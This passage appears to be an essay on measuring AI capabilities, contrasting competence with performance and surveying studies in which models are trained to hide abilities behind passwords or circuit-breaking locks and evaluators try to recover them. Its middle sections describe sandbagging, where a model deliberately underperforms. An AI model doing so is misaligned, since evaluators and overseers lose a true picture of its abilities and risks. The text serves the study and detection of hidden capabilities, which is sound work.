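Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance mostly in one direction. When a model does well, researchers ask whether it took a shortcut, but when it does badly, they often assume it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this an anthropocentric bias, because psychologists who test people worry about both mistakes. They see a similar bias in dismissing a model's method because people don't do it that way. A model that adds by looking up memorised sums isn't competent at addition, since it can't handle a new sum, but they think a model with a general method is competent, however strange that method looks to people.

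They define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, so a model lacks an ability if it would fail even when nothing irrelevant interfered. But nobody can be sure when conditions are ideal, and someone defending the model's ability can always ask for better ones. They propose looking inside the model instead. Researchers who trained small models to do a kind of clock arithmetic found that a general method could form while memorised answers were still hurting performance. Finding such a method is good evidence of hidden competence, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that the competence is absent, because the researchers may have missed it.

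Another approach adapts an old idea about human ability, that people can do something if they would succeed by trying. A language model may not try in the way a person does, so testers can instead check whether its answers change when they should and not otherwise. A model that is trying to add will change its answer if a tester replaces 23 + 34 with 24 + 34, but not if the tester writes "plus" instead of the sign. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything fails this test, even though it gets the first sum right.

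On this account, a model lacks an ability if it keeps failing when it tries, whatever the prompt and settings. This distinguishes a model that refuses to write a fraudulent email from one that tries and does it very badly. Someone can still propose another prompt, so the search never quite ends, but a hundred real attempts that fail are much better evidence that the ability is missing than a hundred refusals.

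The same test is useful for facilitated communication. In the Finnish study, the typing matched the word the facilitator saw far more often than the word the child saw. If answers change with what the facilitator has seen, and hardly at all with what the speller has seen, they are answers to the facilitator's question.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, ask evaluators to say what they mean by capability before they measure it. Most AI tests report only the share of correct answers. Evaluators could instead give more credit for harder questions, as many school tests do, or state which skills each question needs and estimate each skill separately. The second method allows for mistakes by someone who has the skill and lucky guesses by someone who doesn't.

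Jo and Wilson analysed the answers of seven open models in four ways. One model got the same share of questions right on two tasks, but its estimated ability was lower on one because that task's questions were easier. Ratings of social reasoning rose markedly for the same set of answers when the analysis added world knowledge as a separate skill, because some of the wrong answers could then be attributed to missing knowledge instead of poor social reasoning.

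Adding the extra skill amounts to making an excuse for the model, but one that other people can check. The analyst has to say which questions require world knowledge, and a model that fails those should also fail others that require it. In Jo and Wilson's approach, a model lacks a skill if its estimated mastery is low under a stated theory. They don't claim that any one theory is correct, and they recommend checking whether the conclusion holds under others. A company could still choose the most favorable theory after seeing the results, so publishing the choice beforehand would help.

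Whether a harness's help matters also depends on what is being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a language model plus its harness. If the claim is about the agent, it is no problem for the harness to do half the work, just as a handler's help is no problem when the claim is about a dog and handler as a team. A problem arises when someone credits one partner with what the two did together, as with shared authorship in facilitated communication.

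### Planting an ability and looking for it

To estimate how often a test misses a real ability, researchers need subjects who are known to have it. They can't create a person with a known hidden ability to spell, but they can create a model with a known hidden ability. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

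Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on some problems also improved results on others, even those locked with a different password. When the examples were often wrong, fine-tuning didn't fully recover the hidden performance, however many examples the researchers used.

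Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the search harder. One team locked abilities in some models but not others, and a second team didn't know which were which. The password had to improve the score by at least ten percentage points and couldn't contain any information about how to do the task, which ruled out the dictionary problem. Prompting was unreliable. Training on one correct answer to a question from the test restored full performance in every locked model, but training on other kinds of task did not.

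Training on that one answer sometimes improved the unlocked models too. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that the model was hiding an ability, because the example may have taught it something or shown it what kind of answer to give. The same problem arises when advocates say that a speller's success after months of practice reveals an ability that was always there.

The newest results make fine-tuning look less dependable. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues tried several methods on four locked versions of a Mistral model. Two had password locks like those of 2024, and two had a different lock called circuit-breaking. Each pair included a base model and one that had also been trained to follow instructions.

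| Method | Password, base | Password, instruction-trained | Circuit-breaking, base | Circuit-breaking, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
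| The team's method, which adjusts selected parts | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

The figures are the share of questions answered correctly. No standard method worked best on all four models. A tester who only fine-tuned the instruction-trained model with the password lock would have seen 18% or 21% and thought the model weak, but five examples in the prompt produced 51%. On the base model with the other lock, the same five examples produced only 27%, while fine-tuning reached 58%. Testers who want to rule out a hidden ability evidently have to try several methods.

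Niyigaba and colleagues identify attention heads (small components of a model that combine information from different words) whose activity changes when the ability is hidden. In related experiments, they hid the ability by instructing models to answer wrongly, and switching off the chosen heads raised scores. As a control, they also switched off the same number of random heads. This gave inconsistent gains and often lowered scores, so the improvement didn't come merely from disturbing the model.

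Experiments like these let a tester estimate how strongly a failed search counts against a hidden ability. Suppose the methods recover nine out of ten planted abilities and never create one that wasn't there. If there was a 50% chance of a hidden ability before the search, the chance after a failed search is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9%. If the methods recover only half of the planted abilities, the chance is 33%.

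Planted abilities may not resemble the ones that testers miss by accident. Taylor and colleagues warn that locked models may be easier to unlock than others, and all of their locked models came from one original. Some researchers also intend these experiments as preparation for models that deliberately underperform, which might be harder to catch.

When prompts and training fail, researchers can look for signs of an ability inside the model, the equivalent of a dog lingering at the target without alerting. A model can give the same wrong answer whether it is hiding the right one or never learned it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by reading signs of recognition from the model's internal activity. The signs remained when the knowledge was hidden but recoverable, and disappeared when training had removed it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found an ability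 that appeared in the probabilities a model gave to possible answers but not in the answers themselves. It doesn't claim that this is common. Millière and Rathkopf warn that information can be readable inside a model without affecting what the model does, and this applies to both methods.

### Caution without credit

Safety evaluators have a good reason to take "not yet elicited" seriously, since missing a dangerous ability could be catastrophic, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out. If a failed search leaves a 9% chance that a model can help someone make a weapon, that may well be enough to justify extra safeguards. The potential harm is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the ability any more likely to exist.

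A teacher can treat a silent child as someone who understands, but doing so gives a court no reason to accept a typed accusation attributed to the child. Similarly, a company may take precautions against an ability that nobody has elicited, but it shouldn't advertise that ability.

Caution also needs a limit, because some undiscovered prompt might make almost any model dangerous, and nobody could ever release a model if that possibility were enough to prevent it. Unlimited effort to draw out an ability would also stop testing whether the model already had it, since with enough training engineers can teach a model things it couldn't do before. A model that needs one example probably had most of the ability already, while engineers have probably taught the ability to a model that needs a hundred thousand.

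So evaluators should report how much effort they made. Taylor and colleagues gave their searchers 160 person-hours without training and another 80 with it, plus up to 16 examples to train on. These hours exclude time spent preparing methods before the searchers received the models. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists other details to report, including the exact version of the model, its settings and tools, and any limit on the amount of text or number of queries.

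*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as out of a model's reach if the model gets no correct answer in 128 tries. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is then about 3 ÷ 128, or 2.3%. A rate that low would rule the model out for most paid work. It is more worrying if the task is dangerous and an attacker can easily recognise a success, since it would produce about 23 successes in a thousand tries. This upper bound applies only to the prompt and settings used in those 128 tries.

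Stating a limit on the effort allowed makes it possible for either side to be shown wrong. If evaluators say that a skilled team with 240 hours and 16 examples can't get a model past a certain score, another team can refute them by doing it. If a critic says that such a team would find the ability, a failed search counts against the critic. When a better method appears, evaluators can run it on the same model, which won't be more tired or better practised than it was the first time.
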